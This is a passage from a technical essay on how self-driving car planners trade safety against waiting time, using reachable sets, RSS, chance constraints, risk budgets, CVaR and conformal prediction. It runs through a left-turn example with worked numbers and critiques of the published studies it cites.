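The reachable sets now only have to cover the time it takes to drive a short stretch and stop, so they stay small. Many plans that look unsafe at first become safe a moment later, once new measurements narrow down what the other drivers can do.

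In the left turn, this lets the ego vehicle commit later. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and has 3.5 metres of junction in front of it before the oncoming lane, it can move forward for 1.5 seconds, reach 3 metres per second and still stop short of the lane. It doesn't need to be sure of the oncoming car until then, and it needs 2.5 more seconds to get clear. If the oncoming driver might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the gap the ego vehicle needs falls from 5.2 seconds to 4.5. The gap cannot fall below 4 seconds, because the ego vehicle can no longer stop safely once it is in the oncoming lane.

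Pek, Koschi and Althoff demonstrated their framework on a simulated motorway, where the emergency manoeuvre took the car onto the shoulder, and on an urban scene that BMW had recorded. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) tested their safety software on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The car carried out only safe paths, even in a severe test that paired the software with a planner unaware of other traffic.

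The evidence about time is weaker. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an article from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Althoff says the simulations showed no loss of driving performance. But tests on critical scenes cannot measure how often the car would fall back on an emergency manoeuvre during an ordinary trip, and a passenger would notice even a few needless stops.

### Overriding the planner only near danger

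A safety filter overrides the planner only when the car is close to a position it could not escape from. Leung and colleagues find these positions by working backwards from a collision to every arrangement of the two cars from which the other driver could force a crash, however well the ego vehicle responded. These arrangements form the backward reachable set. It is smaller than the reachable sets that fill the road because the calculation lets the ego vehicle react at every moment.

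For each arrangement, they compute the separation that would remain if the other driver took the most dangerous actions possible and the ego vehicle responded as well as it could. A negative value means a collision that the ego vehicle could not prevent. The calculation took about 70 hours on a desktop processor, but they did it once in advance, so the ego vehicle only has to look up the result. When the computed separation drops to 0.05 metres or less, the filter rules out any steering or braking that would let it drop further. The ego vehicle then picks the remaining action closest to its original plan.

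Leung and colleagues tested the filter on a full-size car at about 8 metres per second. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited distance, as cars do where a motorway entrance and exit overlap. The other car was virtual, and a person with a joystick sometimes swerved it blindly at the real one. They compared three controllers: one only followed the plan, one added the filter, and one dropped the plan near danger and took the most evasive action available. The controller with the filter was almost as safe as the evasive one and almost as efficient as the one that only followed the plan.

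"Efficient" here refers to the forces on the car, so a high score means gentle driving. Leung and colleagues mention time taken as an alternative measure but do not report it. A filter does not make an overly cautious planner less cautious, so any time it saves would come from letting engineers install a less cautious planner than they would otherwise be willing to use.

The guarantee did not fully hold on the real car. The computed separation fell below zero with all three controllers, and in one trial it fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 metres in a few tenths of a second. There was no crash, but for a moment a perfectly malicious driver could have caused one. The researchers attribute this to their model of the self-driving car, which assumed that the steering could move instantly. Turning it from one extreme to the other actually takes about two seconds. Intervening at 0.5 metres might have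 given the steering enough time, but it would also have prevented the car from swapping lanes at all, even next to a careful driver.

The filter could also be too cautious. Because the model let the human driver change direction instantly, the ego vehicle sometimes swerved away from a car that was driving only slightly off-centre in its own lane.

### Assuming lawful driving until someone breaks the law

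The reachable set also shrinks if the planner leaves out behaviour that breaks traffic rules. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) demonstrates this for a road with a no-passing sign by computing everywhere the other cars could go and then removing whatever would be illegal. Pek and colleagues apply such assumptions to each vehicle separately and drop them for any vehicle that violates them, so if one driver crosses the centre line, only that vehicle's set grows.

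By the time a driver has broken a rule, though, there may be no safe path left. Benciolini, Fink and colleagues designed a planner for this case in *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The planner first makes an optimistic plan, which accepts a small probability of collision. It then checks whether, after the first step of that plan, the car could still find a path that is safe against everything the planner assumes others might do. If so, the car takes the step. If not, the planner looks for such a path from the car's current position. If somebody has broken the assumptions and no such path exists, it chooses the path with the lowest probability of collision.

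They compared this planner with an earlier planner of theirs, which worked out and stored an emergency manoeuvre at every step. They ran both in two simulated scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. The costs in the table combine departures from the car's preferred speed and position with the effort of steering, accelerating and braking.

| Scene | Cost, new planner | Cost, earlier planner | Reduction in computing time |
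|---|---|---|---|
| A car overtakes on a German motorway | 0.283 | 0.302 | 70% |
| Traffic brakes suddenly on a US highway | 100.7 | 102.9 | 55% |

In the first scene, nobody breaks the planner's assumptions. The car follows the optimistic plan until the overtaking car goes by, then switches to a fully safe one. In the second scene, the traffic brakes harder than the planner assumed possible, and no safe path remains. The new planner brakes and steers left, much as several human drivers did in the original recording. The earlier planner follows its stored manoeuvre and brakes in the middle of its lane, although the reasoning behind it no longer holds.

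The second scene is a good argument for having a plan for when assumptions about the other driver fail. The evidence on efficiency is weak because it comes from only two scenes, in which the costs differ by just 6 and 2 per cent. The saving in computing time would not have made the car move any sooner, since even the slower planner took 23 milliseconds and replanned every 100. Both planners also started with optimistic assumptions, so the comparison does not show how much time optimism saves over always planning for the worst case.

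Benciolini and colleagues admit that minimising the probability of collision may be the wrong goal once a crash is likely. For example, a 40 per cent chance of a minor impact can be better than a 30 per cent chance of one twice as severe.

More recent work tries to estimate the limits on what other drivers might do from how those drivers behave. For instance, *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) learns reachable sets while the car is driving and uses them in branching plans.

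### Agreeing on the assumptions

All of these methods need somebody to decide what other drivers might reasonably do. If each company decides privately, a regulator cannot easily compare the companies' guarantees. The standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022) addresses this problem. For a list of common driving scenarios, it sets out the minimum assumptions that a developer's safety model has to consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake.

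The 2022 edition is still the active standard. An amendment, 2846a-2025, adds scenarios with lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and the formal version would follow in the summer. The group's voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing values for the assumptions, updating them as a situation develops and checking them afterwards.

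According to IEEE's working group page, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee that the overall system is safe. A car that complies with it could still fail to see a motorcycle.

### Guarantees that hold only within their assumptions

One objection is that people break these assumptions, for example by running red lights or drifting across the centre line. *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a document from Mobileye, says that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident", which could be misread as saying that it will never be in one. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to cars with human drivers, is worded more carefully and says that the guarantees apply when everyone complies.

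RSS can also permit driving that ends with somebody hurt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a pedestrian waiting at a red light to cross the road, where the car may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car hits them and, under RSS, is not responsible. Most people would probably accept that rule, since traffic could hardly move without it, but it does more to keep the car from being at fault than to keep the pedestrian safe.

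Defenders reply that no stronger guarantee is possible, because no car in traffic can be absolutely safe. Every planner therefore relies on assumptions about other drivers, and a formal method at least makes them explicit. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) likewise describes avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision as "neither meaningful nor possible". RSS also addresses bad driving, because its fifth rule requires the car to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

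Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the alternative, showing that a car is safe by driving alone, is worse. They want a fatality rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers, and calculate that demonstrating it this way would take about 30 billion miles. Any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

The defenders are right that absolute safety is impossible, and the complaint is weak against a company that states its assumptions plainly. But their reply does not show that any particular set of assumptions is good enough. That depends on how often drivers violate the assumptions and what happens when they do, and no proof can settle either question. It also depends on whether the model fits the car itself. Leung and colleagues had to drive their car to find out that their model did not fit it.

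It is easier to measure how often drivers brake harder than expected or jump a red light than to check whether the car will kill someone once in a billion hours. Drivers do both far more often than they die in crashes, so the measurement takes far fewer miles. Engineers can then choose b_max from data and work out how much time the car would lose with a safer value.

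## Planning to a limit on the probability of a crash

Engineers who have measured how often drivers accelerate or brake hard can do more with the data than choose a worst-case limit. They can give the planner the frequencies and let it accept a small chance that something rare will happen. Every manoeuvre then has to satisfy a chance constraint:

probability of a collision ≤ δ

A chance constraint requires the probability of a crash to stay at or below a limit δ (delta), which might be 1 in 1,000. A plan that exceeds the limit is ruled out however much time it saves, whereas in a weighted sum of safety and efficiency, a large enough saving in time can make up for extra risk.

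### From a probability to a distance

A Gaussian forecast is a bell curve of probability centred on the car's most likely position, so the limit is easy to convert into a distance. Suppose the next oncoming car is travelling at 13 metres per second, and its driver's acceleration averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared. The ego vehicle needs four seconds to get clear. In that time, the oncoming car will most likely travel 52 metres, with a standard deviation of 4 metres.

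A Gaussian quantity exceeds its average by more than 3.1 standard deviations once in 1,000 times. To meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, the ego vehicle needs the other car to be 3.1 × 4 = 12.4 metres further away than the forecast alone would require. The table gives the margin for other limits, and the mean wait if cars arrive at random at 1,200 an hour.

| Limit | Standard deviations | Margin | Required gap | Mean wait |
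|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 9.3 metres | 4.7 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 12.4 metres | 5.0 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1 in 50,000 | 4.1 | 16.4 metres | 5.3 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 in 100 million | 5.6 | 22.4 metres | 5.7 seconds | 12 seconds |

If drivers' behavior followed a bell curve, lowering the limit on the probability of a crash from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million would add only about four seconds to the wait.

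The margin must be much larger if the planner cannot assume a bell curve. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses Chebyshev's inequality instead, because the largest error along a path does not follow a bell curve even if the error at each moment does. For any distribution with a finite standard deviation, the chance of landing more than k standard deviations from the average is at most 1/k². A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires a margin of about 32 standard deviations, or 126 metres in the example. The short margins in the table depend on knowing the shape of the forecast far from its centre.

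A chance constraint can also use the probability that the oncoming driver will turn, which Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does not use. This reduces the required margin only slightly unless the planner is nearly certain that the driver will turn. If turning would pose no danger, a 1 in 1,000 limit on the probability of a crash requires a margin of 12.4 metres when the driver is certain to go straight, 11.9 metres when the chance of going straight is 70 per cent, and 9.3 metres when it is 10 per cent.

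### Adding up the risk of each step

A planner checks for collisions at many moments, perhaps 50 during the turn. Calculating the probability of a collision at at least one of them is slow, so many planners use Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If the risk at each of the 50 moments stays below 1 in 50,000, the risk of the whole turn stays below 1 in 1,000.

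The stricter limit at each step raises the margin from 3.1 to 4.1 standard deviations and the required gap from 5.0 to 5.3 seconds. A worst-case planner that allowed for 2 metres per second squared of acceleration would need only 5.2 seconds, so using probabilities no longer lets the planner accept a shorter gap.

The sum overstates the risk because it counts the same crash many times. A driver who accelerates hard enough to be in the ego vehicle's way after 3.9 seconds will usually still be in the way after 4. For two steps A and B, the exact rule is

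P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and Boole's inequality leaves out the last term. If the same 1 in 50,000 drivers would cause a collision at every step, the true risk of the turn is 1 in 50,000, and the sum overstates it fiftyfold. The sum is nearly exact only when the dangerous events hardly ever coincide.

Splitting the allowance evenly also wastes some of it, because the ego vehicle cannot hit the oncoming car before reaching that car's lane. A joint chance constraint limits only the total, so the planner can save nearly all of the allowance for the last moments of the crossing, which brings the margin back towards 3.1 standard deviations.

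### Spending a risk budget

*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a racetrack example to show that a planner with a joint chance constraint can exceed its risk limit if it keeps replanning. The track has two sharp curves. Taking either one fast carries a 10 per cent chance of crashing, taking it slowly carries none, and the limit for both together is 10 per cent. The planner takes the first curve fast, which uses up the whole limit. If the car survives, the planner replans with a fresh 10 per cent limit and takes the second curve fast too. The total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 per cent, nearly double the limit. A planner that looks N steps ahead can exceed its limit by a factor of up to N.

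They use one risk budget for the whole manoeuvre. At each step, the planner looks for the best plan whose total risk fits within what is left. It then deducts the risk of the next action and of an emergency stop immediately afterwards. If no plan fits at the following step, the vehicle makes that stop, whose risk the planner has already deducted. For long trips, engineers can add a little to the budget at every step. Huang and colleagues proved that the total risk never exceeds the budget if the forecasts are right.

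The test of the method took place in a simulated trailer yard, where the ego vehicle met another vehicle turning left at a T-junction. The limit on the probability of a crash was 1 per cent, and each planner made 1,000 runs. Every planner was designed to minimize a quantity called navigation cost.

| Planner | Collisions | Navigation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once and never replans | 0.7% | 24.68 |
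| Replans, ignoring what it will observe later | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replans, assuming the likeliest later observations | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The risk-budget planner used its entire allowance. Compared with the planner that ignored later observations, it had ten times as many collisions and a cost only 0.6 per cent lower, which would be a very bad trade-off on a real road. Huang and colleagues chose such a loose limit so that they could count collisions in a reasonable number of runs. The evidence is weak for their conclusion that the optimistic planner in the third row broke the limit. It had 15 collisions where 10 were allowed, but a planner that met the limit exactly would have 15 or more about one time in twelve.

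Their second simulation is closer to the left-turn example. The ego truck turned left behind another vehicle, while an oncoming truck had a 70 per cent chance of turning right and a 30 per cent chance of going straight. With a limit of 1 in a million, the risk-budget planner had a 9.6 per cent lower cost than the planner that ignored later observations, and about the same cost as the optimistic planner. So a stricter limit made the budget more valuable. None of the planners crashed in 1,000 runs, but that is too few runs to confirm a limit of 1 in a million.

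The researchers also ran the planner on a real heavy truck, with simulated vehicles around it for safety. The planner replanned 20 times a second. When a simulated truck turned, it used most of its allowed crash risk at the turning point.

Huang and colleagues count a stationary vehicle as safe, even if another vehicle then hits it. That may be reasonable at trailer-yard speeds, but it leaves a gap in the guarantee for turns across traffic. At a public junction, an emergency stop could leave the ego vehicle across the oncoming lane, and the risk budget would not include the chance of being hit there.

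### Averaging the worst outcomes

A limit on the probability of a collision treats a scrape and a fatal crash alike. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 per cent.

Suppose a planner simulates 1,000 futures for each of two plans. Creeping forward leads to eight collisions at 3 metres per second, and turning quickly leads to five at 13 metres per second. A limit of 5 collisions in 1,000 rules out creeping and permits the quick turn. CVaR instead averages the impact speed over the worst 1 per cent of futures, which here means the worst ten, counting a future without a collision as zero. This average is lower for creeping, at 2.4 metres per second, than for the quick turn, at 6.5. CVaR therefore addresses the concern of Benciolini and colleagues that the plan with the lowest probability of collision may not be the least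 harmful.

Engineers can also apply CVaR to the distance between vehicles. If the average clearance in the worst 1 per cent of futures is positive, then fewer than 1 per cent of futures contain a collision. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) therefore describes CVaR as a conservative substitute for a chance constraint. In the left-turn example, if the forecast is Gaussian, averaging the worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes requires a margin of 3.4 standard deviations instead of 3.1, which adds only about one metre.

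CVaR can still make a planner freeze. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that requiring zero risk at every step may leave the car with no permitted action, so it allows risk up to a cap at each step. CVaR also depends on the worst outcomes in the forecast, which are the part engineers know least about. If a planner samples 100 futures, it has only one from which to estimate the worst 1 per cent.

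### Setting margins from past errors

Conformal prediction avoids assuming a bell curve by setting the margin from errors that the forecasting software has already made. Engineers collect K past forecasts that played no part in training, measure each error, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a failure rate ε (epsilon), the margin is the error whose place in the list is

(K + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

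Suppose there are 19 forecasts of where an oncoming car would be after four seconds. The error in each is how much further the car travelled than forecast, and the four largest errors are 5.1, 6.0, 7.4 and 11.8 metres. For a failure rate of 10 per cent, the formula gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the margin is the 18th smallest error, 7.4 metres. The ego vehicle then needs a gap of 4.6 seconds.

This works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined list. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case the margin covers it. The forecasts can come from any model, but a bad model produces large margins.

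Stricter limits require more data. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, the formula sets the margin at the 20th smallest error, but with only 19 errors to rank, the margin is infinite. To get a finite margin, engineers would need at least 99 past forecasts for that rate, 999 for 1 in 1,000, and almost 100 million for 1 in 100 million.

The guarantee holds on average across the situations that the data represent. A margin that covers 90 per cent of drivers overall could cover 99 per cent on quiet streets and far fewer outside a school. The guarantee also requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference, so data from sunny afternoons would not support a guarantee for icy mornings.

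*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows why accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe paths can mislead. The researchers asked a general-purpose vision-language model whether a planned path, drawn on an image from the car's front camera, was safe. In the driving simulator CARLA, the model flagged only 4.6 per cent of the paths that led to a collision. Calibrating one threshold for safe and unsafe paths together raised this to 70.9 per cent, still short of the 90 per cent target, because safe paths were much more common and dominated the average. Calibrating unsafe paths separately raised it to 89.6 per cent.

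That improvement would slow the car down a lot. False alarms rose from 0.3 to 51.8 per cent of safe paths, so a car that braked at every alarm would brake for about half of its safe plans. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so ordinary driving might produce fewer alarms. But calibration only determines how cautious the car must be with its existing model, and a monitor that cannot distinguish safe paths from unsafe ones can meet its safety target only by flagging nearly all of them.

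Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, found that better use of the forecast can reduce this drawback. Using 300 driving sessions from nuPlan, a collection of recorded traffic for testing planners, they calibrated the forecast clearance between the ego vehicle and everything around it. They did this for the path the planner finally chose, because choosing among many candidates can favour paths whose clearance is overestimated.

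With a single forecast of the traffic, reaching a 10 per cent failure rate required subtracting 1.43 metres from the estimated clearance. Using the average of the worst sampled futures instead reduced this correction to 0.03 metres. The share of plans certified as free of contact between vehicles rose from 68.7 to 87.3 per cent. On new sessions, the actual clearance was at least as large as the certified clearance more than 93 per cent of the time. The planner's choices stayed the same throughout, so the study shows that less conservative certificates are possible but does not measure any time saved. A 10 per cent failure rate is also far too high for a car deciding whether to pull out in front of traffic.

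Conformal prediction can also narrow down a set of candidate paths. *SafePath* (2025) does this for navigation with large language models. It reports an average collision rate of 0.13 per cent, against 0.27 per cent for an earlier system, on nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives. As in other tests on recorded traffic, the surrounding cars could not react to the chosen path.

### When the car's own caution changes the traffic

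Suppose engineers record oncoming drivers while the ego vehicle waits at the junction, then use the errors in their forecasts of those drivers to set a new margin. With that margin the car starts to go, and the oncoming drivers brake or swerve in ways they never did while it was waiting, so the recorded errors no longer describe the drivers it meets. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, because the margin and people's behaviour each depend on the other.

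In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, a margin calibrated only once was supposed to contain the pedestrian's path 90 per cent of the time, but it contained almost none of the paths. Leaving the predicted region did not necessarily mean getting hit, because the simulated pedestrian moves away from the car.

They restored it by adding an allowance for how much the pedestrian's path could shift when the car changes its plan. The car starts with a generous margin, drives, measures the new errors, and shrinks the margin only as far as the allowance permits. The final margin was about 0.78 metres, compared with 0.54 for the calibration that failed. To calculate the allowance, engineers need a bound on how strongly people react to the car, and for human drivers that bound would be another assumption to check.

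Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, instead recalibrated repeatedly until the margin almost stopped changing. They simulated two vehicles crossing an open area, with only the ego vehicle using a margin. They counted a run as successful if the ego vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Margin | Collisions | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
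| None | 43% | 57% | 6.1 seconds |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 90.5% | 7.6 seconds |
| Recalibrated | 0.5% | 96.5% | 6.7 seconds |
| Recalibrated, with the forecasting model retrained | 1.5% | 97% | 6.8 seconds |

Calibrating only once made the ego vehicle too cautious, and it sometimes got stuck in a deadlock. The other vehicle left the predicted region in only 0.3 per cent of forecasts, although the target allowed 15 per cent. Recalibrating saved about a second per run but led to a few collisions.

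When three vehicles all used margins, those calibrated only once were instead too small. Vehicles left the calibrated regions in 40.4 per cent of forecasts, against a target of 10 per cent. Engineers therefore cannot assume that an out-of-date margin will be overly cautious. Recalibrating and retraining reduced the figure to 7.1 per cent, but when the researchers kept recalibrating without retraining, the margins began to drift again.

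Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the car. *When Environments Shift* (2026) enlarges the predicted regions to allow for differences between the calibration data and the road. *CoCoNav* (2026), designed for robots in crowds, continuously adjusts its margins in response to forecast errors. Its guarantee covers only the long-run failure rate. Good forecasts later could offset a run of bad ones at one junction, so the guarantee does not limit the risk at that junction.

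### How rare behaviour breaks the guarantee

The failure rates in these studies are far too high for a car that drives all day. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, point out that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for every ten seconds of driving means one failure about every three hours. They estimate that human drivers have a failure rate below 1 in 10 million and argue that automated cars need a rate of about 1 in 100 million. In the studies they surveyed, no planner with an explicit guarantee used a limit below 1 in 1,000.

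They tested whether forecasts could support a stricter limit, using highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They made the task unrealistically easy. Every test case had close matches in the training data, the models were given the lane each driver was heading for, and each forecast had to be accurate for only two seconds before the next one replaced it.

Gaussian forecasts were roughly right for probability limits down to 1 in 100. Below that, drivers left the predicted region far more often than predicted, and combining up to four Gaussians did not help. The forecasts were also too wide to be useful in ordinary traffic, because a region of five standard deviations around a car extended into the neighbouring lanes, which would make it difficult to drive alongside.

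This casts doubt on the large safety gains that the left-turn table shows for small increases in distance. A driver who suddenly accelerates hard to beat the ego vehicle through the junction is not an extreme case of the small speed variations behind the standard deviation. Moving from 3.1 to 5.6 standard deviations along the bell curve adds ten metres without making any better allowance for that driver.

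Cheng and colleagues also tried quantile regression, which learns the boundaries of a region directly from data without assuming a bell curve. It did better for common events but failed for rare ones, because almost no examples fell outside the boundary. The amount of data it needed grew in proportion to 1/δ, in line with a known theoretical minimum. By extrapolation, a limit of 1 in 100 million would require trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates over several orders of magnitude, but most developers could not drive even a hundredth of that distance.

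Conformal prediction removes the error from assuming a bell curve, but it does not solve the shortage of data. It needs almost 100 million exchangeable examples for the same limit, and the forecasts from one drive are not independent of each other.

A wrong forecast seldom causes a crash by itself, because the ego vehicle and the other driver can both brake. In Binny and Dixit's two-vehicle test with recalibration, the other vehicle left the predicted region in 12 per cent of forecasts, but only 0.5 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The probability of a crash can therefore be much lower than the failure rate of the forecast. To work out how much lower, engineers also need to know how often braking fails and whether it fails in the same situations as the forecast. Cheng and colleagues argue that redundancy works well for sensors because their failures can be independent, but that independence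 is not a fair assumption for predictions of human behaviour. Two models trained on ordinary drivers are likely to make wrong predictions about the same unusual driver.

They themselves propose learning ordinary behaviour from data and covering rare behaviour with explicit rules about how drivers treat each other. One rule might be that a driver does not pretend to yield and then speed up to hit the merging car. This brings back the kind of assumptions that RSS makes. Some drivers will violate them, but engineers can at least count the violations.

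A limit on the probability of a crash, such as 1 in 1,000, is more useful as a setting for caution than as a measurement of crash risk. Lowering it will generally make a car more careful, but multiplying it by the number of turns is not a reliable way to predict crashes. The planner still needs to be able to stop the car safely when other drivers do something the forecast missed.

### Adjusting caution to the planner's uncertainty

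A fixed margin makes the car equally cautious whether or not its training has prepared it for the situation. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, designed a planner that becomes more careful in unfamiliar situations. They trained several neural networks to forecast traffic, each on a different random sample of the same data. The networks' forecasts tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. The planner scores each possible action under every network's forecast, keeps the lowest score, and takes the action whose lowest score is highest.

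This leads to the same choice as ordinary planning when the networks agree. When they disagree, at least one usually predicts a bad outcome for a bold action, so the planner brakes.

The researchers tested it on 300 versions of a left turn across traffic in CARLA, running each 50 times. Some versions were common in the training data and others never appeared there.

| Planner | Runs without a collision | Average speed |
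|---|---|---|
| Always efficient | 96.57% | 4.95 metres per second |
| Always avoids the full reachable set | 100% | 1.02 metres per second |
| Adjustable, with 2 networks | 99.2% | 4.57 metres per second |
| Adjustable, with 5 networks | 100% | 3.95 metres per second |
| Adjustable, with 20 networks | 100% | 3.19 metres per second |

With five networks, the planner was nearly four times as fast as the one that always avoided the reachable set, and neither had a collision. The five-network planner averaged 4.95 metres per second in familiar cases and 1.57 in unfamiliar ones. This is stronger evidence of recovered time than most of the studies above provide, because the experiment measured speed directly and compared planners on the same turns.

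The number of networks affects how cautious the planner is, because adding one can only lower the worst result. Five was the fastest setting without a collision in these 300 cases, but new cases might require more. Fifteen thousand runs without a crash are consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 1 in 5,000 turns. The networks can also all be wrong if the training data contain nothing like the driver ahead. The planner's forecasts assumed that the ego vehicle's actions would not affect other drivers, although the simulated drivers did react to it.

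Uncertainty does not always call for slower driving. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a full-size off-road vehicle that predicts how uncertain the vehicle's own movement will be on rough ground. The team found a direct penalty on uncertainty hard to tune, because a fast vehicle's movement is always very uncertain, and in open country this does no harm. Their planner instead accounts for what the uncertainty could lead to, such as sliding into an obstacle. It drove faster and more safely than their earlier software, which relied on hand-written speed limits near hazards. Similarly, if an oncoming driver at a junction might take either of two exits and neither route crosses the ego vehicle's path, the ego vehicle does not need to wait to find out which one the driver will take.

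## When a better forecast lets the car go sooner

A better forecast saves time only when it changes what the self-driving car does. If the car would wait at a junction whether the oncoming driver was 70 or 90 per cent likely to turn, the extra accuracy saves no time there. How accurate a forecast needs to be therefore depends on how sure the car must be before it goes.

### How sure the car must be

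Suppose waiting for the oncoming car costs ten seconds and the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. The wait then costs about 5.6 cents. If a crash costs $1 million, going now pays only if

probability of a crash < $0.056 / $1,000,000

which is about 1 in 18 million. At exactly that probability, the car would save 50,000 hours of waiting for every crash it caused.

Both prices are illustrative, but the limit on crash risk stays small under most reasonable changes. If five more cars with one person each are queuing behind, the wait costs 33 cents and the limit rises to 1 in 3 million. With no queue and a scrape that costs $10,000, the limit is 1 in 180,000. The strictest limit that Cheng and colleagues found in their survey was 1 in 1,000, which would make sense for a ten-second wait with no queue only if a crash cost $56.

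The probability in this calculation is the extra risk of going now rather than waiting. Waiting has its own risks, such as being rear-ended while stationary, and the car still has to make the turn later. If waiting is nearly as dangerous as going, the case for waiting is much weaker than the 1 in 18 million figure suggests.

The ego vehicle will crash into the oncoming car only if the other driver continues straight and neither car then avoids the collision. The probability of a crash is therefore the chance that the driver continues multiplied by the chance that, if so, neither car avoids the collision. The table shows this product for two forecasts and three invented values of the second chance.

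| Chance of a crash if the driver continues | Crash risk if 95% likely to turn | Crash risk if 99% likely to turn | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Wait in both cases |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50 million | Wait at 95%, go at 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 1 billion | Go in both cases |

Raising the forecast probability of a turn from 95 to 99 per cent makes the manoeuvre five times safer, but it changes the decision only in the middle row. When the oncoming car is close and fast, both forecasts are thousands of times too uncertain for the self-driving car to go. When the oncoming car is far away and could easily stop, 95 per cent is already enough.

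The two chances are also linked, because a driver who signals left and then goes straight on may be distracted and slow to brake.

### Improvements that change the decision

Suppose a self-driving car meets 1,000 oncoming drivers whom its software expects to turn, and 50 of them go straight. If the software gives every driver the same 5 per cent chance of going straight, and the chance of a crash when one does is 1 in 100, the car waits for all 1,000. With better software that is wrong about only ten drivers, the car would still wait for all 1,000.

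Now suppose the software is still wrong about 50 of the 1,000 drivers, but it can pick out 600 who have clearly committed to turning, and all 50 mistakes are among the other 400. Its accuracy is still 95 per cent, but the car can now go in front of those 600 drivers because the software separates the nearly certain cases from the doubtful ones.

"Nearly certain" here means that fewer than 1 in 180,000 of those drivers go straight. To be reasonably confident of that from records alone, engineers would need about 540,000 similar drivers, none of whom went straight. Physical evidence can help more. A driver who has slowed from 13 to 5 metres per second can stop in about 8 metres instead of 34, assuming a one-second reaction time and moderate braking. A driver who slows down is more likely to turn, and a crash is easier to avoid if they go straight after all.

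A forecast can also save time if it reaches high confidence sooner or predicts a car's arrival time more precisely. In the earlier gap calculation, an exact forecast of the next car's motion cut the mean wait from 13 seconds to 4. A test of whether the software can tell turning drivers from those going straight would not measure that improvement.

### Pricing injuries, and who bears the risk

Many people object to putting injuries and seconds on the same scale, because enough time savings worth five cents each would then outweigh a broken leg. It is reasonable to think that no amount of convenience should outweigh an injury like that.

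Every moving car imposes some risk, so any setting for caution implies a price, even if nobody writes it down. This is the usual reply to the objection, but it does not fully answer it, because the implied price may not be the reason for the setting. Someone might limit the risk to other people because the car's operator owes them that much care, without believing that a large enough payment would make more risk acceptable.

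The calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses. The passenger and the company save ten seconds, while the oncoming driver bears part of the risk and saves no time. Drivers can perhaps accept this from one another, since they all turn left across other people. That argument is weak for a cyclist who never rides in robotaxis and is much more likely than a driver to be hurt in a collision with one. A fairer rule would first limit the risk to people outside the car, perhaps to what a careful human driver would impose, and trade risk against time only below that limit.

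Anyone who refuses to put a price on injuries will probably want the probability of a crash to be even lower than 1 in 18 million, so improving the forecast from 95 to 99 per cent is less likely to change a decision.

### How researchers score forecasts

Most forecasting competitions measure distance. If d₁, d₂ and so on up to d_T are the distances between where the software expected a car to be and where it actually was at T successive moments, then

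average displacement error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

final displacement error = d_T

Suppose a forecast of the oncoming car is wrong by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.5 metres after one, two, three and four seconds. Its average displacement error is 2 metres and its final displacement error is 4.5 metres.

Because a driver may do several things, competitions often let the software submit several paths, commonly six, and score only the one closest to what happened. If five of the paths go straight and one turns, the software still scores well when the driver turns.

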